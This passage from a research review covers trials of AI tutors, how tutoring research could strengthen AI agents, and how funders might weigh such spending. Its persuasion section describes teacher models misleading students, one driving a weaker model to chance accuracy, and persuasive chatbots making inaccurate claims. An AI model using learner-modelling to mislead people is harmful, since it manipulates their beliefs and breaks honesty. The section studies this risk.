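None of these differences was statistically significant after correction, and the later comparisons involved students who took part at different times. Instructions of this kind greatly improved some models' scaffolding scores on *MathTutorBench*, but it is unclear whether the instructions help people learn more.

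Teaching style was no better at predicting learning gain. Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between learning gain and how often a tutor showed the teaching behaviours in the first table is −0.01. Opus 5 showed the behaviours most often but came tenth on learning gain. The human tutors showed them least often, but the behaviours were counted by a program that searches transcripts for certain words and patterns, and its counts for speech and typed chat may not be comparable.

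Expert tutors who compared lesson plans and practice problems also tended to prefer Anthropic's models, particularly Opus. Students disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's mathematics answers, the highest rate for any model, yet they gained 13.0 points with it. These ratings may have little to do with learning, but the gains are so noisy that even a fairly good measure of teaching could have shown no correlation with them.

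Ranking models by an overall average may also hide differences, such as some models being better with beginners and others with advanced students. In mathematics, the differences in student gains between tutors varied with both the topic and the student's starting level by more than chance would explain, though no tutor was clearly best for any one group.

### Why the tutors might look alike

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that speed may help explain why some weakly rated tutors did so well. GPT-5.4 mini typically replied in 1.9 seconds and GPT-5.5 Pro in 31 seconds, and students sent more messages to faster tutors. In the mathematics sessions, students who sent more messages did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice gained more.

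Multiplying these links gives a very small effect. A reply that took 10 seconds longer was associated with 5.2 fewer student messages, which at 0.52 correct problems per ten messages means 0.27 fewer correct problems. Ten more correct problems were associated with a gain of 5.6 points, so 0.27 fewer would reduce the gain by about 0.15 points. Even this estimate may be too high, because motivated students probably practise more and learn more whatever the tutor does. The links were also not significant in the verbal sessions.

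A simpler explanation is that much of the benefit came from an hour of focused practice. The trial had no group that worked through GRE problems without a tutor, so it can't show how much the conversation added. If practice accounts for most of the 6.15-point gain, good and mediocre tutors would produce similar results.

The subject may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the models. GRE mathematics goes no further than a second course in high-school algebra, which all of these models probably know well. If there is a capability threshold for teaching, all 12 may have been past it. A trial of more advanced material would be more likely to reveal any advantage of the stronger models.

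The comparison with human tutors is less certain than the headline result suggests. AI tutoring was 0.58 points behind human tutoring, with a 90% interval from 2.18 behind to 1.03 ahead. In the verbal section it was 2.19 points behind, and the trial did not establish equivalence there. Only nine human tutors taught each subject, and a simpler analysis that grouped students by tutor but did not adjust for their first test scores did not show equivalence in either subject. The students took their second test immediately, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later. Handshake AI funded the work and recruited the students through its company's platform.

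### A supervised tutor in British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools that used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint and the other 74 got a tutor. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM wrote before the pupil saw it.

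| Help after a mistake | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring outperformed hints by 26 points when pupils tried the same question again (first column), but by only 4.5 points on the next unit (second column). Tests that cover only the problem just discussed can therefore greatly overstate how much a tutor has taught.

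Pupils did 5.5 points better on the next unit after tutoring from LearnLM than after tutoring from a human alone, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 better. Google and Eedi put the probability that LearnLM's help was better at 93.6%. This is promising for supervised AI tutoring, but it is little evidence on whether special training for teaching was necessary, because no pupils worked with an ordinary Gemini model under the same instructions. The platform also gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer, so the model did not have to diagnose it.

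The supervisors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages with at most a tiny change, and a later review of their edits found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Their most common reason for stepping in was to change the pace. LearnLM would keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had understood it and wanted to move on. Some pupils became so frustrated that they lost interest in the question. A rubric that rewards every extra guiding question would miss this problem, and LearnLM might have done worse without supervisors to correct it.

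### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested what happens when schools simply make an AI tutor available. Their trial ran for two school years in daily sessions for pupils behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned whole grades within each school to practise on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, or to continue their usual remedial work. Khanmigo relies on OpenAI's technology, according to LA School Report. It gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers.

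Assignment to the program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimated effect was 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this last figure as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But all of these estimates combine the effect of the tutor with that of about half an hour of extra Khan Academy practice a week, and the comparison grades often used other practice software.

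The gains were close to what Khan Academy practice produces without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice with Khanmigo in a year raised scores by 0.0072 standard deviations. A separate study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found 0.0047 on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently. But the estimate with Khanmigo is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor could have added nothing or a good deal.

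Message records from the second year make a large contribution seem unlikely. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly very short:

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
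| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row is difficult to interpret because a tutor that asks one small question at a time will get many one-word answers, even from a pupil who is thinking hard. But few pupils asked questions of their own, and most did not ask the tutor for help when they were stuck.

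In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo from a button that pupils had to click to a window that opened by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take part throughout practice, but that version reached schools after the trial.

The same problem arose with an AI tutor for literacy in two other school districts. According to LA School Report, children were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) quotes Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, saying that use never came close to the amount needed to find out whether the tutor worked.

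### Mixed results at universities

University students have done both much better and much worse with AI tutors. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had Harvard students take one physics lesson in a well-designed class and another with an AI tutor. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students learned about twice as much with the tutor, measured immediately afterwards. Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, points out that the instructor's team had built the tutor around the unit's exact aims and problems. The trial did not compare the tutor with an ordinary chatbot, so the gain could have come from the model, the team's teaching materials or both.

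*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite from a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the university's online learning platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated grade losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university.

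Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced existing learning activities, which would fit the harm that the plain chatbot caused in the Turkish experiment. However, less activity on a platform does not necessarily mean less studying, because students may have done some of the work with the tutor instead. Final grades also depend on who marks the work, and with 30 instructors, a few unusually strict or generous ones could shift the result. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which students had the tutor, would provide more convincing evidence.

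Two other university trials did not find that access to an AI tutor harmed learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 students textbook material to study for an exam and paid them for good results. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports no significant effect on performance in an introductory marketing course, where students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less.

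Payment for good results may explain part of the contrast. Students who want to learn the material will use a tutor to learn it, while students who want to finish their coursework may use one to save effort. The same model could then help one group and harm the other.

### Whether the model or the students' engagement is the limit

A tutor's average effect depends on how often students use it when they need help and on how much they learn each time they do. As a rough approximation,

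$$\text{average benefit} = \text{use} \times \text{benefit per use}$$

Suppose talking to the tutor after a mistake makes a pupil 10 percentage points more likely to solve a similar problem later, and pupils talk to it after 17% of their mistakes. The average benefit per mistake is then 1.7 points. A much better model that raised the benefit per use to 15 points would increase the average to 2.6 points, while getting pupils to use the existing model after half of their mistakes would increase it to 5.

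In Tennessee, low engagement therefore probably limited learning more than the model did. The GRE trial largely removed that limit by paying adults to spend an hour with the tutor and excluding those who barely took part. Its results are much better evidence of what a model can teach a willing student than of what a school would gain by buying access.

But the two factors are not independent. Students may ignore a tutor because its help isn't very useful, and in that case a better model would help them more and also be used more. Part of a human tutor's job is to keep the student working, so a model that could do this would be a better teacher even if its explanations were no better. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether voice, vision or memory of the student would engage students more. Chalkbeat quotes their suggestion that human attention may be the key ingredient. If so, even much more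 capable models might not provide it. In the literacy study, though, human encouragement raised use without raising achievement.

More capable models could even reduce engagement if they take longer to answer. In the GRE trial, students sent GPT-5.5 Pro about 14 messages an hour, fewer than they sent any other AI tutor. It was also the slowest, taking 31 seconds to answer. Its students still gained 15.7 points, but they were adults who were paid to stay. A 12-year-old in a remedial class might not wait that long for a hint.

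Low engagement also makes it very hard to tell good models from bad ones. Suppose conversations with Khanmigo produced a quarter of the 0.08 standard deviations gained in the second year, and a stronger model would double that contribution. The difference between the models would be 0.02 standard deviations. If earlier test scores explained 70% of the variation in later ones, a trial that assigned individual pupils to one model or the other would need about 12,000 pupils per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

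If pupils had to use the tutor after every mistake and the difference became five times as large, about 470 pupils per model would be enough. Oreopoulos and Low tried required use in one class in the same district. The AI tutor improved pupils' accuracy on the next question. Its effect on a short test a week later was positive, but small and imprecise. Repeating the experiment with a weak and a strong model, in enough classes to measure the effect on the later test precisely, would show whether pupils who use a tutor learn more from the stronger one.

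## What tutoring research gives to agents and other AI systems

Work that makes a model a better tutor could also strengthen AI systems that act on their own. Developers could train other models on a tutor's explanations, pre-train them on educational text, or build the tutor's memory and planning software into an agent. They could also use the tutor's skill at inferring a person's beliefs to change that person's mind. Few experiments have tested for these effects, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other questions.

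### Teaching other models

To make a small model reason well, developers often have a stronger model solve thousands of problems, then fine-tune the small one to reproduce the written reasoning. This is called distillation, and the two models are called teacher and student. The simulated students that practise with tutors retain nothing once the conversation is gone. Distillation, however, changes the student's parameters, so an improvement in its unaided score on new problems is a real learning gain.

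The models that are best at solving problems aren't always the best at teaching other models, which suggests that solving and teaching are different skills. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 teacher models using five small student models. Each teacher answered the same 100,000 requests, and the researchers trained students on the answers. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost every student, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 405-billion version.

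Xu and colleagues explain this by compatibility, comparing a large model's answers to a college textbook in a primary school. But their measure favours some teachers for reasons unrelated to learning. GPT-4 was the worst of the seven teachers in one comparison. They attribute this to its shorter answers, because the GPT judges that scored the students tend to give longer answers higher scores. The best teacher in that comparison was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size was not always a disadvantage. All 20 models were also simply answering requests, and their answers were not intended as teaching.

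In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI trained a model to teach other models. Their teacher, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, receives a problem and its solution and has to write an explanation that connects them. In one problem, the task is to find the range of $x^4 + 4x^2 + 4$ when $x$ is zero or more. The teacher is given the answer, every number from 4 upwards, so it only has to explain that the expression equals 4 at $x = 0$ and grows from there without limit.

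A second small Qwen model plays the student, and the teacher's reward for an explanation is

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is higher when the student gives a high probability to the correct solution after reading the explanation. The second is a penalty for steps that would surprise a student who had seen only the question and the explanation so far. Without the penalty, the teacher could earn a high reward by announcing the answer. Suppose announcing it gives an $r^{\text{SS}}$ of −0.1 and a penalty of 5, while explaining it step by step gives −0.3 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards are −0.6 for announcing and −0.35 for explaining, so explaining earns the higher reward.

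This penalty serves much the same purpose as the penalty for answer leakage in a tutor's reward, but it is computed from the student's own predictions, so there is no separate judge to exploit. Both terms also give extra weight to the worst word or step, so the rest of a long explanation can't make up for one baffling leap.

Cetin and colleagues trained new students on the teacher's explanations of about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They compared them with students trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters:

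| Student and source of explanations | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, before | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7B student, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B student, taught by the 7B teacher | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B student, before | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
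| 32B student, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32B student, taught by the 7B teacher | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did at least as well as a model almost 100 times its size, even when the student was larger than the teacher. It is less clear that the small teacher did better. On AIME, which has 30 questions, it led by one question with each student. Its largest lead, on GPQA with the 7B student, was nine questions out of 198, which could be due to chance.

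DeepSeek-R1 also contributed to the small teacher's success. Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the teacher on a public set of reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. They then had this version write 16 explanations of each problem and trained a student on those with the highest reward. That student achieved 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had produced. On the averages above, this would be a gain of about 6.7 points, compared with 10.3 after reinforcement learning. A small model that had the solutions and a good way to choose among its own explanations could therefore provide most of the benefit.

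They also compared two teachers of the same size, one rewarded for solving problems and one for explaining them. A 7B student that learned from the solver's raw reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning averaged 38.6%, slightly worse than before it was taught. Cleaning up the solver's reasoning with another model raised the average to 43.9%. The student taught by the explainer reached 50.5%. The explainer had the solutions and the head start from DeepSeek-R1's examples, so the reward can't account for the whole gap, but this is still good evidence that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it the best teacher.

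The skill also carried over to a new task. Without further training, the teacher explained solutions to a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Students trained on these explanations beat a model trained directly on the puzzle with reinforcement learning.

So explaining well to models is strongly linked to building models that solve problems, though these tests all use short problems rather than long agent tasks. Only a narrow part of teaching carried over, because the Sakana teacher never looked at a student's attempt, asked a question or decided how much help to give. Some methods called teaching are even less like tutoring. In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a teacher writes reasoning for another model to learn from, but its reward comes from competing with a frozen copy of itself and doesn't depend on whether the student improves.

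### Whether teaching models and teaching people are the same skill

If teaching people and teaching models took the same skill, developers could improve tutors for people by having them practise on model students, and tutoring work would apply directly to distillation. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing this. It built on *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), which judges an explanation by how well a student model can imitate its teacher on new examples without the explanations. Fernandes and colleagues trained explanations to raise that score, and found that the explanations also became more like those people would give.

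That is encouraging, but these explanations only marked which words or parts of an image had mattered to a decision. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with human explanations but did not test whether people learned more from them, and an explanation can resemble a good teacher's without helping a particular reader understand.

*The Assistance Dilemma* gives reasons to expect the two skills to diverge. Its tutors practised on a language model, and the paper notes that such students lack human working memory, human emotions and the misconceptions children develop as they grow up. A model can follow several pages of reasoning that check each result in two ways, and may learn more from the checks, but a 13-year-old would probably struggle to follow them. The penalty for surprising steps has the same weakness, because a step that is predictable to a Qwen model may surprise a child.

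No published study seems to have ranked the same models both by how much model students learn from them and by how much people do. To check whether the two rankings agree, researchers could choose two models that differ greatly as teachers of models and give each several hundred human students. They could measure how well models teach other models by having each one explain the same problems, then training a separate copy of a small model on each set of explanations. Doing this with the 12 tutors in the GRE trial by Northcutt and colleagues would be less useful, because the human gains in that trial were too noisy to rank the tutors reliably.

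### Educational text as training data

Good explanations can also strengthen models during pre-training. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft described phi-1, a small programming model. They kept only the web code that a classifier rated as useful for a learner and added about a billion tokens of textbooks generated by GPT-3.5. In a trial with 350-million-parameter models, one trained on unfiltered code solved 12% of the problems in a standard programming test. Filtering the code raised this to 18% with less training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%.

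The full phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 51%, well ahead of many larger models of the time. Much of that score came from a final stage of training on short programming exercises that were fairly similar to the test. The small trial is therefore better evidence for the value of educational text than the 51% score is.

FineWeb-Edu applied the idea to ordinary web pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had a Llama model rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for how useful they would be in teaching up to about grade-school level, then trained a small classifier to copy those ratings. They kept the pages the classifier scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. A model with under 2 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU after training on these pages, compared with 33% after the same amount of training on the unfiltered set. On ARC, a set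 of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

Microsoft later made synthetic text central to training larger models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained largely on such text, much of it written by GPT-4o. Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o on graduate science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%). Copying GPT-4o can't by itself explain those higher scores, although the developers also used carefully filtered web pages and further post-training.

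Explanatory text therefore has a well-established effect on general capability. But while a page that explains borrowing in subtraction states the method and the reasons for it, a tutoring conversation in which a pupil gets 26 + 38 wrong may end before anyone states the right answer. A model that learns to predict every word of that conversation also learns to predict the mistake. Sonkar and colleagues' models got worse when trained on the students' side of such conversations, while training on the tutors' side barely changed their general scores.

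Training a model on dialogue can help if the dialogue spells out the reasoning. In *MIND* (2024), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia had a language model rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations, then pre-trained another model on the conversations. Compared with training on the original pages, this raised the second model's score by 13.4 points on school word problems, 2.3 on competition mathematics and 4.6 on MMLU. The conversations worked best when one speaker knew less than the other, perhaps because the expert then had to fill in steps that the page had skipped. However, these were explanations in the form of a dialogue, and nobody had trained the expert to withhold information.

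FineWeb-Edu has about 80,000 times as many tokens as the replies in the OmniEdu training set, which total 16 million. A tutoring dataset of that size can affect a model in post-training but would have almost no effect in pre-training. The project's methods for writing or choosing good explanations could still affect pre-training if a developer applied them to web text.

### Software that tutors and agents share

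A tutor that works with a student for months has to remember earlier sessions, plan ahead and look things up. Agents need the same abilities for long tasks. *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system that is itself an agent. It gathers evidence before making a plan, works through up to ten steps with tools, revises the plan if it fails, and then writes an explanation at the student's level.

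After each session, the system stores a summary, the plan, and a record of each step, including tool results. Three further agents search these records and update a profile of the student's history, unresolved confusions and what to try next time. A weakness counts as resolved once the student answers correctly and stops asking about it. A programming agent could use almost the same design to remember which fixes had failed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on agents inspired their memory design, so in this case the idea went from agents to tutoring.

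They also tested whether the tutor's problem-solving software helps with tasks that have nothing to do with students. They switched off the learner memory and the course materials, then ran the remaining software with five language models. These are the average scores across the models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Model alone | With the tutor's solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 81.1% | 81.9% |
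| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 63.4% | 69.1% |
| HLE (500 questions) | Expert academic questions | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| LiveBench | Reasoning puzzles | 66.7% | 87.4% |
| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant | 30.3% | 46.8% |

Zhao and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.4%, but they turned off most of the system's tutoring features. That weakens what otherwise looks like the clearest case of tutoring work strengthening agents. The solver could also run code on every benchmark and search the web on GAIA, and the paper doesn't say whether the models could do either when tested on their own. GAIA tasks often require finding information online, so web search alone could explain much of the gain there. On GPQA, where such tools help less, the average gain was under one point.

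The tutoring tests show how much the switched-off parts had contributed. Zhao and colleagues had a language model play students in 270 tasks, and another model rated each tutor on ten qualities from 1 to 5:

| System | Average of ten ratings | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tutor | 3.53 | 4.24 |
| Solver without memory or course index | 3.70 | 4.17 |
| Full system without learner memory | 3.80 | 4.22 |
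| Full system | 3.91 | 4.59 |

The general solver supplied nearly half of the improvement over the simple tutor, so the part it shares with ordinary agents was also useful for tutoring. Learner memory, the part most closely tied to the individual student, added 0.11 points to the average and accounted for all of the improvement in personalisation. Zhao and colleagues never tested the memory on agent tasks, so the experiment does not show whether it would help an agent.

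Simulated people are another shared tool. DeepTutor gives its simulated students mistaken beliefs stated in the first person, such as a wrong idea about which way energy flows in a light wave, and instructs them not to give these beliefs up too easily. A developer of a customer-service agent could adapt the instructions to simulate a confused customer. The flaws would carry over too. A simulated customer who agrees too readily would make the agent look better than it is, just as an overly agreeable simulated student does for a tutor.

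Rewards for whole conversations may be the strongest candidate for an idea that moved from tutoring to general AI. Adak and colleagues list a 2024 method by Shani and colleagues among the ways to train tutors over many turns. Shani and colleagues designed it as a general algorithm for learning from preferences between complete conversations, and in one of their test environments, a model taught another model about a random topic. Tutoring was a convenient test because a teacher's early choices affect the rest of the lesson. The same algorithm could be used to train a negotiator or an agent that asks its user questions.

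Some researchers also expect work on agents to help tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues kept the software around their tutors minimal, but they think better software would improve the tutors, partly because it has greatly improved agents' scores on interactive puzzles.

### From teaching to persuasion

A tutor estimates what a student believes and chooses what to say to change it. Persuasion requires the same two steps, and the Bayesian teacher model does not require the target belief to be true. Suppose the learner who was torn between "even" and "multiple of four" has a dishonest teacher, who wants them to believe "multiple of four" although the rule is "even". If the teacher shows 4 and then 8, the learner's belief in the true rule falls from 0.5 to 0.14. Both numbers fit the true rule, so the teacher has misled the learner without saying anything false.

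A language model that can identify where another model needs help can also identify where a wrong explanation would do the most damage. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a teacher model estimated how a weaker student model would reason and intervened where its explanation was likely to help most. When told to mislead instead, the teacher could reduce the student's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

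In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. To find out whether training a model to teach makes it more persuasive, somebody would have to measure its persuasiveness before and after the training.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Post-training for persuasion increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Making models larger or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. As with tutoring, a good part of the models' skill at persuasion came from what developers trained them to do.

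The small effect of tailoring weakens the case that better learner models would make much better persuaders. The most persuasive models in the 2025 study mainly gave people a lot of relevant information, which is closer to explaining than to diagnosing. They also made more inaccurate claims. A tutor's training would usually penalise false claims, but such claims can help a persuader if the listener doesn't check them.

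Tutors may still learn more about a person than those political chatbots did, because a tutor can observe the same student for a year and see which explanations changed their mind, while a conversation about a tax policy lasts a few minutes. Nobody has shown how much such a record would add to persuasion, and the 2025 result does not rule out a large effect.

### What is most and least reusable

These parts of tutoring work differ a good deal in how much they offer to developers of agents. The order below is a judgement, and only the top and bottom places rest on much direct evidence:

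| Part of tutoring work | Use for other AI systems | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Training data for other models | Strong in both distillation and pre-training |
| Memory | Keeping track of long tasks | Likely, but tutors mostly borrowed it from agents |
| Learner modelling | Choosing what to teach a student model, or how to persuade a person | Demonstrated between models, uncertain with people |
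| Curriculum knowledge | Choosing educational text and ordering training tasks | Good for choosing text, weak for ordering tasks |
| Misconception data | Teaching a model to find errors in reasoning | Plausible but little tested |
| Answer withholding | Very little for an agent working alone | Probably none, and possibly harmful |

Of the capabilities ranked here, agents need memory most often. It ranks below explanation because agent developers already have memory systems, and nobody has shown that one designed for students works better on other tasks.

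Curriculum knowledge is less clearly useful to AI developers. A school syllabus puts fractions before algebra, but that order suits children. An Olympiad problem may be easier for a model than counting the letters in a word, so developers usually learn more from seeing which problems their own model fails. Misconception data has a similar limitation. A model that can find the first wrong step in a pupil's subtraction might also check an agent's reasoning, but agents probably don't make many of the mistakes that children make.

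Withholding answers is the part of tutoring least useful to autonomous agents, because an agent repairing a program has no student to leave the work to. The habit could even hinder them, as it may have hindered the reward-trained tutor that became worse at solving problems itself. *The Assistance Dilemma* suggests that rewarding a model for what users can later do on their own may also work for other assistants meant to build users' abilities. A coding assistant for trainee programmers could be trained this way, but the method would still require a trainee to teach.

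## What money spent on tutoring changes

Money spent on tutoring can also speed up the development of AI agents, for example by producing explanations that other models train on. A funder who wants AI to strengthen people needs a way to tell whether a grant would favour learners or just advance AI in general.

### Differential development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies are very hard to enforce, and that for some dangerous ones a single breach could be fatal. Governments and funders can more easily influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines should come before easy ways of making biological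 weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally.

Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022), which names three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Anders Sandberg gives examples of each in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, which draws on the paper. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture for power plants, modify the risky technology. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing its source. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk.

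Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in an essay. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. Buterin also wants technology to spread power instead of concentrating it. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants developers to focus in the near term on AI tools that respond to people's intentions rather than highly autonomous agents.

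Tutoring fits best as a substitute for agents. A bookkeeper who learns to write a short program, for example, has less need to hand the accounts to an agent. Tutoring could also work as a safety measure, because people who understand a subject can better check an agent's work in it. Bostrom did not discuss tutoring, but he thought there was a strong case for technologies that make people smarter. He put superintelligence on the same list because it could help with other risks. A funder who shares that view may not see faster progress on agents as a drawback.

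The main weakness of the case is that tutoring affects AI risk only indirectly. Sandberg expects differential development to work best when a technology acts directly on the problem, and less well with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. Teaching pupils fractions doesn't itself make any AI system safer, so the benefit depends on what many of them later do with their knowledge. Most AI tutors also run on general-purpose models.

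### A test with two ratios

Let $T$ be how much a sum of money improves what learners can later do without help, and $A$ how much it improves agents. Spending on tutoring is differential if

$$\frac{T_{\text{tutoring}}}{A_{\text{tutoring}}} > \frac{T_{\text{general}}}{A_{\text{general}}}$$

The units don't matter as long as they are the same on both sides. All the numbers below are invented:

| $10 million spent on | Effect on teaching | Effect on agents | Ratio |
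|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Tutoring, no major spillover | 6 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Tutoring, one strong spillover | 6 | 53 | 0.11 |

Without the spillover, tutoring easily passes. But suppose the project publishes a way of rewarding long conversations that makes agent developers' training 1% more efficient. If they spend $5 billion a year on that training, they save $50 million. At the rate in the first row, that adds 50 units to agents, so the project favours agents more than general AI spending does. A 0.54% saving would make the two ratios equal.

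The funder won't know in advance whether this will happen. If the chance is 10%, the expected effect on agents is 3 + 5 = 8 units, and the ratio is 0.75, which still passes. The chance of spillover would have to exceed 54% to reverse the answer. The spillover's effect would also be smaller if agent developers would soon have found the same method themselves.

The ratio is the right test for a developer dividing a budget between tutoring and general AI. A philanthropist who might otherwise pay for vaccines also has to ask whether the grant does more good than harm, and whether vaccines would do more good. Without the spillover, the hypothetical grant produces two units of teaching for each unit of agent progress, so it does more good than harm only if the harm from a unit of agent progress is less than twice the good from a unit of teaching.

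Nobody knows the real ratio for general AI spending, but some evidence hints that it is low. Northcutt and colleagues note that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, Google's Gemini Flash models rose from 76% with version 3.5 in May 2026 to 89% with version 3.8 in September. In their own trial, students gained no more with version 3.7 than with version 3.5, though the trial could have missed a real improvement and did not include version 3.8. If general progress does help agents this much and learners this little, a tutoring project doesn't need a very high ratio to pass.

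### Five things money can buy

The word "tutoring" covers projects with very different ratios. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far:

| What the money buys | Effect on learners | Effect on agents | Ratio compared with general AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger base model | Uncertain, perhaps small in school subjects | Large | About the same |
| Tutoring data | Moderate | Small for hints, larger for full explanations | Higher if the data is mostly about students |
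| A teaching reward | Large with simulated students, unknown with real ones | Small for the measure of learning, perhaps large for the algorithm | Probably higher, but very uncertain |
| Measurement with real students | Indirect, through better decisions | Very small | Much higher |
| Deployment that keeps students engaged | Potentially large where students rarely use the tutor | Small, apart from revenue | Much higher |

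Paying for a stronger base model is general AI spending, even if the developer sells the result to schools.

When a funder pays for data, what it chooses to collect matters a lot. Clear worked solutions are useful for training almost any model. A record of a pupil's mistake, the tutor's hint and what the pupil could do a week later is much more useful for training a model to teach than for anything else. Such records are also what tutoring research most lacks.

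A funder can separate two parts of a teaching reward. The first is the definition of success, such as a pupil solving a new problem without help, which is of little use to an agent working alone. The second is the algorithm that uses a score at the end of a conversation to improve what the model says earlier. Agent developers also want better algorithms of this kind. A grant could pay for better definitions and use existing algorithms.

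Measurement can redirect sums much larger than its own cost, though it doesn't improve any tutor directly. Suppose a trial costs $500,000 and has a 20% chance of moving a $10 million budget from a project that does nothing for learners to the one in the example, which adds 6 units. The trial is then worth 1.2 units, or 2.4 per million dollars, four times the project's 0.6 per million. Sandberg suggests that money speeds up understudied work most easily and that being unglamorous is often a good sign. Testing pupils in schools probably qualifies, since few studies of AI tutors have done it.

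Spending on deployment looks promising because pupils in the Tennessee trial rarely wrote to their tutor. But a funder should pay for learning rather than minutes of use. Northcutt and colleagues cite research on older tutoring software in which students clicked through hints without doing the reasoning the hints were meant to prompt.

### When general models overtake or absorb a tutor

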